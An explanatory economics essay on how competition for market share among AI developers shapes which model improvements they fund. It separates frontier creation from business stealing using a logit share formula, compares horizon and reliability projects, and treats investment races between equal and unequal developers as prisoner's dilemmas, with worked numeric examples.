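# Business stealing and frontier creation: how competition for market share changes what AI developers invest in

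## Two reasons to invest in a stronger AI model

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models and sell access to them. A developer can profit from a stronger model in two ways. The model may do work that no model could do before, or it may win or protect revenue from work that models already do. Economists distinguish the two because they affect everyone else differently.

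Suppose a developer is weighing two projects, each costing $1 billion. (The figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the models.) The first would let its model turn raw drug trial data into a finished safety filing without an expert correcting it, which we assume no model can do yet. Drug companies would pay $1.2 billion for that. The second would match a better coding model that a rival has just released. Buyers spend $10 billion on AI coding help, and the developer expects its share to fall from 40% to 28% unless it matches the rival, so the project would preserve $1.2 billion in revenue. Either project would leave the developer $200 million better off, but only the filing project would get a new kind of work done, because the rival's model could already do the coding work.

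*Frontier creation* is the value of the tasks that an investment makes feasible. The filing project is all frontier creation. *Business stealing* is the profit a developer gains by taking revenue from rivals, or by stopping rivals from taking its own. The phrase is standard in economics and implies no wrongdoing. *Installed revenue* is what buyers already pay for tasks that current models can do, here the $10 billion. *Market share* is one developer's fraction of that revenue. Buyers are anyone who pays for the models, including programmers who build applications on them.

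The *investment threshold* is the smallest new task value that makes a project worth its cost to the developer. A $1 billion project that takes nothing from rivals has to bring in at least $1 billion from new tasks. If the same project also protects $400 million of existing revenue, it needs only $600 million from new tasks. The coding project protects more revenue than it costs, so it needs no new tasks.

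### How developers spend and earn

Developers spend most of the money on a model before its first sale. It goes on research and on training, the process that sets the model's internal parameters from very large amounts of data. A single training run for a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Data centres cost far more. The four largest US cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 passed $500 billion, according to figures collected in the same paper. Developers rent much of this data-centre capacity to train models and run them for customers.

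OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The journalist Ed Zitron reported these figures and the Financial Times verified them. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Revenue comes mainly from subscriptions and per-token fees. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Token revenue grows when buyers give models longer jobs, because a model reads and writes more text when it works through many steps. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as the biggest driver of the company's growth. In February 2026, Claude Code was already earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

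A trained model does not wear out, and serving one more buyer costs only the computing for that buyer's requests. A developer has to charge more than this cost to recover what it spent on training. The margin gives it a reason to take buyers from rivals and to keep the ones it has.

Some buyers can switch models easily. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, lets a buyer do this by editing one string of text in a program. Zhang and colleagues, who study its data, caution that its users are the buyers most inclined to switch. The data don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and companies that have tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly. Developers would like to make switching even harder. Rolfes argues in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic needs to embed itself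 so deeply in its customers' work that switching becomes almost impossible.

An AI developer can also lose existing revenue without a rival, because buyers can spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%.

### Private gain and social gain

A project's private gain is what it earns for the developer. Its social gain is the sum of its effects on the developer, its rivals and the buyers. The private gain can be larger or smaller than the social gain.

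The coding project earns the developer $200 million after costs, while the rival misses out on $1.2 billion it would otherwise have won. If buyers would have had an equally good model at the same price either way, they gain nothing, and the three parties together are $1 billion worse off. This loss equals the cost of the project, because the $1.2 billion simply goes to one company instead of the other.

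The filing project has the opposite risk, that the developer may turn it down even though it is worth doing. Suppose the filings are worth $3 billion to the drug companies that pay $1.2 billion for them. The remaining $1.8 billion is *buyers' surplus*, the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay, and the developer collects none of it. The developer would still go ahead if the project cost $1 billion, but would turn it down at $1.5 billion, even though the project would make everyone together $1.5 billion better off. Rivals who learn from the finished model and copy its methods would also benefit, and the developer cannot charge them for that.

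So business stealing leads firms to invest more than would be best for everyone, while uncollected surplus leads them to invest less. Both effects are present in most markets where firms have some power over price, and which is larger depends on the market.

### Where the ideas come from

Economists first worked this out for a simpler decision, whether to enter a market. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that free entry can leave a market with too few firms when buyers value variety, because a new firm with a distinct product benefits buyers by more than it can charge them. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, presented that result alongside the opposite one, that free entry can lead to too many firms. They precisely defined the "business-stealing effect" as occurring when a new entrant causes existing firms to sell less.

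Mankiw and Whinston's model has two stages. Any number of identical firms may pay a fixed set-up cost to enter, and those that do then compete. The model compares the number that enter with the number a planner would choose if the planner could limit entry but not control how the firms behave afterwards. When the firms sell identical products, too many enter if each firm sells less as more firms enter and the price stays above the cost of producing one more unit. This happens because an entrant counts all of its sales as gain, but some of them are taken from other firms, which were earning a margin on them. If the price equals the cost of one more unit, those firms lose no margin and the excess entry disappears.

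The number of excess firms can be large, but the loss they cause is proportionally smaller. In their example with straight-line demand, seven firms enter where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be. The loss is about 8% of all the surplus the market could produce before set-up costs in the first case, and about 4% in the second.

Mankiw and Whinston also prove that, because firms come in whole numbers, a market for identical products can end up with too few firms, but never more than one too few. When products differ, Spence's variety effect returns and the general result no longer holds. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger, because variety always outweighs business stealing under Spence's assumptions, but business stealing outweighs variety under others that Mankiw and Whinston describe.

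Nothing in that model gets better over time, which seriously limits its use for understanding AI. *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1992) models this improvement. In its model economy, growth comes from a sequence of innovations, each of which makes the previous one obsolete. A successful innovator earns monopoly profits until the next innovation arrives.

Part of an innovator's reward is profit that the previous innovator was already earning. Society gains nothing from this transfer, known as business stealing, so it encourages too much innovation. Two other effects encourage too little, because the innovator doesn't collect all the surplus an innovation creates, and later researchers build on it after its own profits have ended. Aghion and Howitt conclude that growth may be faster or slower than would be best. The working-paper version, *A Model of Growth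 Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990), leaned further towards excess, finding a tendency towards too many innovations that is partly offset because each one tends to be too small.

The same model also gives firms a reason to do less research. The more research they expect in the next period, the sooner they expect to lose their profits, and the less research they do now. In the extreme case, no one innovates. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom*, a short commentary by Tjai, applies the model to AI and argues that this has not happened because profits between one innovation and the next remain high enough to justify the spending. That may be true of some of the large cloud companies, but it does not describe OpenAI well, since its costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue. Investors in such a company are presumably paying for later profits, which fast replacement threatens.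 Tjai also sees excessive business stealing in today's frequent releases and duplicated research. This is possible in the model, but the commentary does not measure it.

A parallel line of work, which involves governments as well as firms, began in international trade. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, asked why a country would pay its exporters to sell cheaply to foreigners. In their model, one domestic firm and one foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. A subsidy lets the domestic firm commit to selling more, and the foreign firm responds by selling less. The price falls, but the subsidising country still gains more than the subsidy costs because its firm captures a larger share of a profitable market. Economists call this profit shifting or rent shifting, and it is possible only where firms earn *rents*, meaning profits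 beyond what they need to stay in business.

But the other government can reason the same way. *Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates this with made-up payoffs from the rivalry between the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus. With no subsidies, the United States and Europe each earn 25. If only Europe subsidises, it earns 35 and the United States earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. Each side earns more by subsidising, whatever the other does, so both subsidise and each earns less than half of what it would have earned without subsidies. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

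Those payoffs don't include any benefit to the airlines. Spencer and Brander note that aircraft buyers enjoy lower prices when sales expand, but they place the buyers in a third country so that this benefit can be left out of the example. A contest that looks purely wasteful for the sellers may look much better when the buyers' gains are included.

### Mixed projects and useful imitation

Real projects are rarely as clear-cut as the drug-filing and coding projects, which were deliberately simplified. A model that can work on a program for longer without going wrong may complete jobs that earlier models could not, and it may also keep existing coding customers from leaving. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a working paper on what AI developers choose to invest in, explicitly allows for a developer to want a project for the new tasks it opens up, the existing revenue it defends, or both. Frontier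 creation and business stealing are therefore parts of a project's return, and sorting whole projects into one kind or the other will usually mislead. Even if a developer admits that it is defending its market share, its new model may still do new things.

Catching up can also have social value. *The Task Frontier Race* considers a follower whose improved model still trails the leader's in every respect. The project may be profitable even though it adds nothing to what the best available model can do. But the paper's measure covers only the frontier and does not rule out other benefits, such as price competition and the spread of the technology to more users. A lower price on work that buyers would have bought anyway mostly moves money from developers to buyers. The net gain comes from people who now use a model more or who could not afford one before.

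*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* is an early attempt to measure the cost of excess entry, covering 135 US metropolitan markets. It starts from the same premise, that lower prices or greater variety can offset the business a new station takes from others.

For AI, the price effect looks substantial. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of using a model of a given quality falls by about 70% a year. Nearly all of this fall comes from the arrival of new models rather than from developers cutting prices on existing ones. However, the estimate combines models that lead with models that catch up, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall is due to imitation.

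Three views of AI investment start from these ideas. The first is that the fight for market share makes developers invest too much, because part of what each one earns is only revenue taken from another. The second is that they still invest too little, because buyers and imitators receive most of the value of a better model. The third is more about speed than amount, and holds that competition hurries developers towards a catastrophe that would harm all of them, whichever one caused it.

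## How market share changes which projects get funded

Most projects combine frontier creation with business stealing. *The Task Frontier Race*, an unsigned working paper from June 2026, gives a formula that separates the two parts of a project's return. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, so readers don't have to trust an anonymous author to have done it correctly.

### Splitting a project's return

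Let W be the total value of the tasks a developer's model can do, where each task's value is multiplied by the model's chance of completing it. The formula assumes that a developer's revenue is its market share times W. If W is 100 and the developer has half the market, it earns 50.

A project can raise both numbers. It may make new tasks feasible, worth A in total, and it may bring buyers over from a rival. The developer's gain is its new revenue minus its old revenue:

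gain = new share × (W + A) − old share × W

If we multiply out the brackets and put the two terms containing W together, this becomes:

gain = (new share × A) + (change in share × W)

The developer earns its new share times A from frontier creation. The change in its share, multiplied by W, is the *rent-shifting term*, which measures business stealing. This term covers tasks the model could already do, so it can be positive even if the project makes no new tasks feasible.

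We also need a rule for how far share moves. Economists often use the logit rule, which for two developers is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

Here e is about 2.718, and the lead is how much more appealing buyers find one developer's model than the other's. With no lead, each developer has half the market. A lead of 0.4 gives the leading developer 59.9% of the market, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

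Now take two equal developers, each with a model that can do tasks worth 100. One of them is considering a project that costs 10, adds new tasks worth 4 and raises its model's appeal by 0.4, while the rival stands still. (These are invented round numbers, like those in all the worked examples that follow.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| Value of feasible tasks | 100 | 104 |
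| Revenue | 50.0 | 62.3 |

The project raises revenue by 12.3, so it is worth its cost. Frontier creation accounts for 2.4 of that (0.599 × 4) and rent-shifting for 9.9 (0.099 × 100), so about four fifths of the return is revenue that the rival used to earn.

Suppose instead that buyers never switched. The developer would keep half the market whatever it did, and would collect half the value of any new tasks. To recover a cost of 10, it would need new tasks worth at least 20. When buyers do switch, the 9.9 from the rival covers nearly the whole cost, so the new tasks need to be worth only about 0.2.

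That drop is so large because the example puts the rent-shifting term just below the cost. If the project cost 12, the threshold would be 3.6. The general rule is:

threshold = (cost − change in share × W) / new share

The threshold also depends heavily on how much existing work there is to fight over. With the same cost of 10 and the same step in appeal, it changes as follows:

| Value of tasks already feasible (W) | Rent-shifting term | New task value needed |
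|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 14.8 | none |

Even with no existing work, the developer needs less than 20, because its larger share applies to the new tasks too.

### Why a race can outlast its usefulness

Successful projects add to W. Suppose the rival in the example later catches up, so that both models can do tasks worth 104 and the market splits evenly again. Another step of 0.4 in appeal would now shift 10.3 of revenue, more than the project costs. The developer would pay for that step even if it made no new tasks feasible.

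A model can become more appealing without doing anything new, because its appeal depends on how good it looks next to its rival. A slightly better coding model, for example, may win buyers from a rival whose model already handles most of their work. The value of A depends instead on whether valuable tasks lie just beyond what models can do now.

*The Task Frontier Race* concludes that a slowdown in technical progress is not enough to stop a race. Investment stops when the new tasks, the revenue a developer could win and the effect on its later position are all small relative to the cost of a project. An industry with a lot of revenue and little left to discover could keep spending for a long time.

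The incentive to compete for existing revenue is strongest when developers have similar market shares. Under the logit rule, a step of 0.4 moves 9.9 percentage points of share between equal developers. The same step moves only 3.1 points for a developer with 90% of the market and 4.2 points for one with 10%. A step of 0.4 corresponds to about 0.15 of a standard deviation of capability if Zhang and colleagues' estimate of share sensitivity, 2.74 per standard deviation, is right.

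### Where the line between the parts falls

The split into 2.4 and 9.9 is partly a convention. We could just as well have multiplied the new tasks by the developer's old share and counted the rest as business stealing. Frontier creation would then be 0.5 × 4, or 2.0, and business stealing would be 0.099 × 104, or 10.3. The total is the same, but 0.4 moves from frontier creation to business stealing.

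That 0.4 is the value of the new tasks to buyers who switched from the rival. It can reasonably be counted as frontier creation, because the rival's model couldn't do those tasks, or as business stealing, because the developer earns this money only because it won those buyers.

One reason to prefer the paper's version still holds when the two models start out equal: its figure for frontier creation matches the rise in the developers' combined revenue. Together they earn 100 before the project. Afterwards the investing developer earns 62.3 and the rival 40.1, for a total of 102.4. The paper's version counts that increase of 2.4 as frontier creation, and the other 9.9 of the investing developer's gain is revenue the rival lost.

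If the models are unequal, the rent-shifting term is no longer a pure transfer. Suppose buyers had split evenly between the two models even though the rival's could do tasks worth only 80. With the same switch, the developer would gain 9.9 and the rival would lose 7.9. The difference of 2.0 is a real gain because the buyers who moved to the better model can do more of the tasks that were already feasible, though no new task has become feasible.

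The choice of convention matters more for bigger projects. If the new tasks were worth 50 rather than 4, business stealing would be 25% of the return under the paper's convention and 37% under the alternative. Anyone who states what fraction of AI investment is business stealing should say which convention they used.

### What the formula leaves out

The example's biggest omission is price competition. Both developers earn 50 at the start even though their models are identical. If buyers saw the models as interchangeable, the developers would undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost of running the model, leaving nothing towards training costs.

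*The Power Game* (2026), another unsigned working paper, builds this kind of price competition into part of its model. The developer with the better model earns only the difference in quality, and the one behind earns nothing. In our example, the developer would go from earning nothing to earning 4, the amount by which its model is now better, so it would not spend 10 on the improvement. It would need new tasks worth at least 10, which puts its threshold between the 20 and the 0.2 we found earlier. There is no existing revenue to steal, because competition has already passed it on to buyers as lower prices.

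The other part of the market in *The Power Game* consists of problems that need solving only once, and whoever solves them first takes the reward. The chance of being first follows the logit rule, so this part behaves much like market share. When the two parts are the same size and the developers are level, a small step ahead gains five times as much as a small step back loses. But in the share formula, a small step in either direction from an even split shifts about the same amount of existing revenue.

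AI markets probably fall somewhere between the two accounts, because some buyers can switch models much more easily than others. The harder it is to switch, the more existing revenue a developer has to protect, but it also becomes harder to win a rival's buyers.

The formula also assumes that buyers pay the full value of every task. The drug companies in the earlier example paid $1.2 billion for filings worth $3 billion to them, or 40% of the value. If developers collected 40% of the value of all tasks, the gain in our example would fall from 12.3 to 4.9, and the project would no longer cover its cost. The threshold would rise from 0.2 to about 25. But business stealing would still be four fifths of the return, because both parts of the return would shrink by the same proportion. Conclusions about the mix are therefore safer than conclusions about whether a given project goes ahead.

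Two other simplifications probably make business stealing look larger than it is. With only two developers and a fixed market, each developer can gain buyers only from the other. In practice, some buyers would switch from free models or be new to AI. The formula also holds the cost of a project fixed, although developers bid against one another for computing capacity. In *The Power Game*, the rental price of computing doubles when training goes from using none of the available capacity to half. Doubling the project's cost from 10 to 20 would raise the threshold in our example from 0.2 to 17.

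The formula also leaves out the future, and this omission has the opposite effect. The many-period version in *The Task Frontier Race* adds a third term for the developer's later position. A developer with more buyers sees more of its model's mistakes and can use the corrections in training. If those corrections help the model with tasks it can't yet do, some of today's business stealing will contribute to frontier creation later. If they don't, a large customer base may just make the developer harder to displace.

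### Long tasks and unforgiving tasks

So far, a single number, A, has represented a project's new tasks. But developers also choose between kinds of improvement. A model may fail at a job because the job is too long or because it leaves too little room for mistakes.

*The Task Frontier Race* uses two scales to describe this. *Horizon* is how long a chain of dependent steps a task needs. *Fragility* is how little error the task tolerates. The two are separate, as the paper's examples show:

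| | Forgiving | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Product recommendations, advertising copy | Driving manoeuvres, medical dosage |
| Long | Coding, data analysis | Drug discovery, running critical infrastructure |

Coding takes many steps, but a programmer can run tests, find the mistake and try again. A dosage decision may take only a few steps, but a mistake is harder to correct because a patient who has received the wrong dose can't always be treated in time.

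Retries lower the accuracy a model needs on each attempt at a step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and we can accept failure 5% of the time. Without retries, the model has to get each step right 99.7% of the time. If it can notice a mistake and try again, it needs 94.9%, and with a third attempt it needs 86.3%. Even a 200-step task needs only 93.6% if each step allows three attempts. By contrast, a three-step task that allows no retries and may fail only once in 10,000 times needs 99.997% per step.

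In the paper's model, an AI system succeeds at a task only if it can handle the task's length (horizon) and is reliable enough for it (fragility), so the chance of success is the product of these two probabilities. If a system has a 90% chance of handling the length and a 50% chance of being reliable enough, it succeeds 45% of the time. Solving the length problem completely would raise this only to 50%, while solving the reliability problem would raise it to 90%. The most valuable kind of improvement therefore differs from task to task.

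Developers and buyers can also make a task less fragile without changing the model, by adding tests, human review or a way to undo actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that AI coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors because a person approves the work before it takes effect. A customer-service chatbot that issues refunds without human approval lacks this protection.

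### How well can anyone measure the two scales?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures horizon fairly directly. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many copies of a model could solve them at the same time. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems.

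METR's results also show that models can only do much shorter tasks when a higher success rate is required. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, could do tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% chance of success, but only tasks of about 25 minutes with an 80% chance, according to METR figures collected by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Newer models can do much longer tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

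These lengths are not evenly spaced in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone putting real numbers into the paper's model would have to allow for this.

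Reliability is harder to measure. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the models' tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. However, recent models were better at judging their chances of success and broke fewer of the rules set for them. The study covers only two sets of tasks, so the gap may differ on other tasks.

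The latest METR results fit the distinction between forgiving and unforgiving work, though not perfectly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one test, models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The task is forgiving in that a bad evaluation does no irreversible harm, but software can't check the answer, so it is hard for a model to notice a mistake and try again.

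### Choosing between two projects

Suppose a developer can fund only one of two equally expensive projects. The horizon project gives the developer's model better tools and more time to search for solutions, which mainly helps with long tasks. The reliability project improves the model's basic training and how it checks its own work, which mainly helps with fragile tasks. On a common scale, the horizon project adds 1.0 to horizon capability and 0.2 to reliability, while the reliability project adds 0.4 to horizon capability and 0.8 to reliability.

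Whether improving horizon or reliability creates more value depends on which tasks are just out of the model's reach. The *boundary value* of horizon is the value of the tasks that one more unit of horizon capability would make feasible. The model would do these tasks reliably enough if they were slightly shorter. The boundary value of reliability is the value of the tasks that are short enough but need slightly more reliability than the model has. Suppose the boundary value is 8 for horizon and 10 for reliability.

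The horizon project then makes tasks worth 8 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.2 = 10.0 feasible, and the reliability project makes tasks worth 8 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8 = 11.2 feasible. If the developer's share stayed at half the market, it would earn 5.0 from the horizon project's new tasks and 5.6 from the reliability project's, so it would choose the reliability project.

*The Task Frontier Race* turns this comparison into a cutoff. The horizon project creates more if:

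horizon boundary value / reliability boundary value > reliability given up / horizon gained

Choosing the horizon project gives up 0.6 of reliability and gains 0.6 of horizon, so the cutoff is 1.0. The ratio of the boundary values is 0.8, which is below the cutoff.

Now let buyers switch. Suppose each unit of horizon capability adds 0.10 to a model's appeal and each unit of reliability adds only 0.05, perhaps because buyers can see from a demonstration that a model finishes a long job but can't see how often it would fail. Under the logit rule, a small increase in appeal from an even split raises market share by about a quarter as much. If existing tasks are worth 100, the comparison becomes:

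| | Horizon project | Reliability project |
|---|---|---|
| Earned from new tasks | 5.00 | 5.60 |
| Increase in appeal | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Rent-shifting term | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Total | 7.75 | 7.60 |

The horizon project scores 0.75 higher than the other project on the rent-shifting term and only 0.60 lower on new tasks, so the developer now chooses it even though it creates less value.

In terms of the cutoff, business stealing subtracts the following amount:

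(share slope × W) / (share × reliability boundary value) × (appeal gained / horizon gained)

The share slope is the change in market share per unit of appeal, here 0.25. The horizon project gains 0.03 more appeal and 0.6 more horizon capability than the reliability project, so the cutoff falls by (0.25 × 100) / (0.5 × 10) × (0.03 / 0.6) = 0.25, from 1.0 to 0.75. The ratio of 0.8 is now above the cutoff.

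Business stealing changes the developer's choice only when the ratio of boundary values is between 0.75 and 1.0. In coding, the ratio might be 2, because many valuable jobs are too long for current models but few are too fragile. The developer would then choose the horizon project with or without business stealing. In medical dosage, the ratio might be 0.3, and the developer would choose the reliability project either way. The paper also says that market-share incentives shift the cutoff, but that the underlying tasks still matter.

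But the tilt grows with the value of existing work. If existing tasks were worth 400 instead of 100 and everything else stayed the same, the cutoff would fall to zero. The developer would then choose the horizon project whenever longer tasks had any value, no matter how badly buyers needed reliability.

These cutoffs are approximations for small projects, and the two projects in our example were nearly tied. Some tasks are both slightly too long and slightly too fragile, so they become feasible only when both capabilities improve. If these tasks added value equal to 5 times the horizon gain times the reliability gain, the horizon project would create 1.0 more in new task value and the reliability project 1.6 more. The developer keeps half of that 0.6 difference, and the extra 0.3 is enough to put the reliability project ahead again.

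### What buyers notice

Business stealing favours whatever buyers respond to when they choose between developers, which need not be the ability to do longer tasks. Suppose we swap the weights, so that a unit of reliability adds 0.10 to appeal and a unit of horizon adds 0.05. The cutoff rises to 1.25. If the boundary values were 11 for horizon and 10 for reliability, the horizon project would earn more from new tasks, 6.5 against 6.2. But the reliability project would take more from the rival, 2.5 against 1.75, and would earn more in total, 8.7 against 8.25.

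In both examples, the developer picks the project that creates less because buyers weight horizon and reliability in a different proportion from the boundary values. If buyers used the original example's boundary proportion of 8 to 10, the rent-shifting term would be 2.5 for the horizon project and 2.8 for the reliability project, and business stealing would reinforce the better choice. When the two proportions match, the project that creates more also wins more buyers, at least for small projects. Competition for market share therefore need not distort the ranking of projects, even though it lowers the threshold for all of them.

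There is little evidence on whether the proportions match in practice. Developers may put too little weight on reliability, partly because buyers can't easily judge it before they buy. A company might try two models on 50 jobs each, where one model fails 1% of the time and the other 2%. It would see no failures from the better model about 60% of the time, and none from the worse model more than a third of the time. Even METR does not report the length of task that models can do with 99% success, because measuring this would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

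Public scores don't fill the gap. Rabanser and colleagues note that tests of AI agents usually report a single accuracy figure from a single run, which can't show whether a model would succeed if the test were repeated. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of test scores.

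However, buyers also care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. A bank may be able to act on that concern by running thousands of past cases through each model before signing a contract. In a market of such buyers, a developer could gain more share from a reliability project than from one that lets its model work for longer. Competition for market share may therefore favor reliability projects when the customers are large companies, and projects that let models work for longer when they are casual users.

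Competition can also change how developers rank projects for reasons unrelated to what buyers notice. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show that firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions. They also find that firms work on difficult inventions when these let them keep more of the value. *The Task Frontier Race* can't capture this second effect because it assumes that developers collect the full value of everything. But the effect would be enough to reverse the ranking in our original example, even without business stealing. If the developer could collect 60% of the value of the horizon project's new tasks and 40% of the reliability project's, it would earn 3.0 from the horizon project and 2.2 from the reliability project.

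Such choices would be hard to correct from outside. Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy would have to depend on the properties of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A regulator or funder can see the model a developer released, but usually knows much less about the project it turned down.

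## How one developer's investment changes another's

In the earlier example, one of two equal developers considered a project that cost 10, added new tasks worth 4 and raised its model's appeal by 0.4, while its rival's model stayed the same. Rivals usually improve their models too, so we now let both developers choose whether to fund the same project.

### When both developers can invest

If only one developer invests, its revenue rises from 50 to 62.3 and its rival's falls to 40.1. If both invest, neither gets ahead, so they split the market evenly and each earns half of 104, or 52. After the cost of 10, a developer is left with:

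| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer invests | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| Developer does not invest | 50.0 | 40.1 |

A developer gains 12.3 in revenue by investing if its rival doesn't, and 11.9 if its rival does. Both gains exceed the cost of 10, so each developer invests regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 42 instead of the 50 it would have if neither invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Spencer and Brander described for aircraft subsidies. Together the developers spend 20 to add tasks worth 4, which leaves them 16 worse off.

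These payoffs leave out any gain to buyers, because the share formula assumes that buyers pay the full value of every task. If the new tasks were worth 25 to buyers who paid only 4 for them, the buyers would gain 21, and buyers and developers together would be 5 better off. The developers would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but buyers would be worse off if the developers escaped it.

The dilemma arises when the project costs between 2 and 11.9. Both developers invest, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Below 2, both gain, because each collects half the value of the new tasks. Between 11.9 and 12.3, the project is profitable only for a developer that invests alone, and above 12.3 it is not profitable for either.

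If the developers faced the same choice every year, they might be able to agree to hold back. A developer that broke the agreement would gain 2.3 once, but if its rival then invested every year in response, each would get 42 a year instead of 50 from then on. Developers that cared about later years would therefore have good reason to keep the agreement, as long as each could see what the other was doing. But a training project is hard to observe before the model comes out, and a third developer that never agreed could take revenue from both.

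### When one developer is ahead

Now give one developer an appeal lead of 1, perhaps because buyers prefer its tools, and keep everything else the same. It starts with 73% of the market. The project raises each developer's revenue by:

| | If the other does not invest | If the other invests |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Follower | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The follower's gain of 10.0 is 9.96 before rounding, just below the cost of 10, so the follower doesn't invest regardless of what the leader does. The leader does invest, because its gain of 10.3 exceeds the cost, but it ends up only 0.3 better off, while the follower's revenue falls from 26.9 to 19.8.

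The two developers respond to each other in opposite ways because market share moves most when the split is close to even. If the follower invests, the split becomes more even, and the leader's project then adds 8.5 percentage points to its share instead of 7.1. If the leader invests, the split becomes less even, and the follower's project adds 7.1 points instead of 8.5.

Investment is *defensive* when a developer gains more from it if its rival also invests, like the leader's here. It is *preemptive* when the developer gains more if its rival stands still. *The Task Frontier Race* gives a condition that separates them. Investment is defensive if:

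extra share protected × W > share lost to the rival × A

The left side is the value of the additional share that the project gives a developer because the rival is also investing. For the leader, this is 1.4 points of share on existing tasks worth 100, or 1.4. The right side is the value the developer loses on its new tasks because it sells them to fewer buyers when the rival also invests. The leader loses 7.1 points of share on new tasks worth 4, or about 0.3. The left side is larger, so the leader's investment is defensive.

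For two equal developers, the left side is zero, because the project is worth 9.9 points of share to each whether or not the other invests. The right side is about 0.4, the gap between 12.3 and 11.9. Their investment is therefore only slightly preemptive.

For small projects under the logit rule, the condition depends on the developer's own share. Investment is defensive if:

share > ½ + A / (2 × step in appeal × W)

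With our numbers, the cutoff is 0.5 + 4 / (2 × 0.4 × 100), or 55%. *The Task Frontier Race* suggests that defensive racing is most likely when existing tasks are worth a lot relative to new ones. In the formula, this holds only for a developer with more than half the market. For a smaller developer, a larger stock of existing work makes the rival's investment more discouraging.

Zhang and colleagues prove a result of the same form in their own model of demand. With their estimate of share sensitivity, a rival's progress lowers the value of improving a model unless that model has more than about 68% of the market. In their data, the largest share of all OpenRouter use, including free models, is the 47% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held in February 2025. The same model took 83% of paid revenue, so whether it passes the threshold depends partly on what counts as the market. The result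 also assumes fixed prices and applies to single models, while developers usually sell several.

If the result is right, most investment in AI models is preemptive. A preemptive investor would gain even more if its rivals stopped investing, although developers sometimes cite their rivals' spending to explain their own. In the equal example, a developer that cancelled its project would raise its rival's gain from 11.9 to 12.3. One developer holding back would therefore not persuade the other to do the same.

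### Who invests at which cost

Two developers facing one project can end up in four ways: both invest, neither does, or one of the two invests alone. Which of these happens depends on the cost and on how close the developers are:

| Cost of the project | Equal developers | One leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Both invest | Both invest |
| 10 | Both invest | Only the leader invests |
| 11 | Both invest | Neither invests |
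| 12 | One invests, and it could be either | Neither invests |
| 13 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

At a cost of 11, the leader would invest to defend itself if the follower invested, but the follower never does, so neither invests. Two equal developers would both invest at that cost. A market with a clear leader can therefore have less investment than a market of equal developers, even with the same technology and costs.

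The follower can also be the only one to invest. Copying is often cheaper than inventing, so suppose the follower's project raises its appeal by 0.8 instead of 0.4 for the same money. The follower would then gain 19.9 if the leader did not invest and 17.1 if the leader did. The leader would gain at most 12.2 from its own project. If each project cost 15, only the follower would invest, despite its lower market share.

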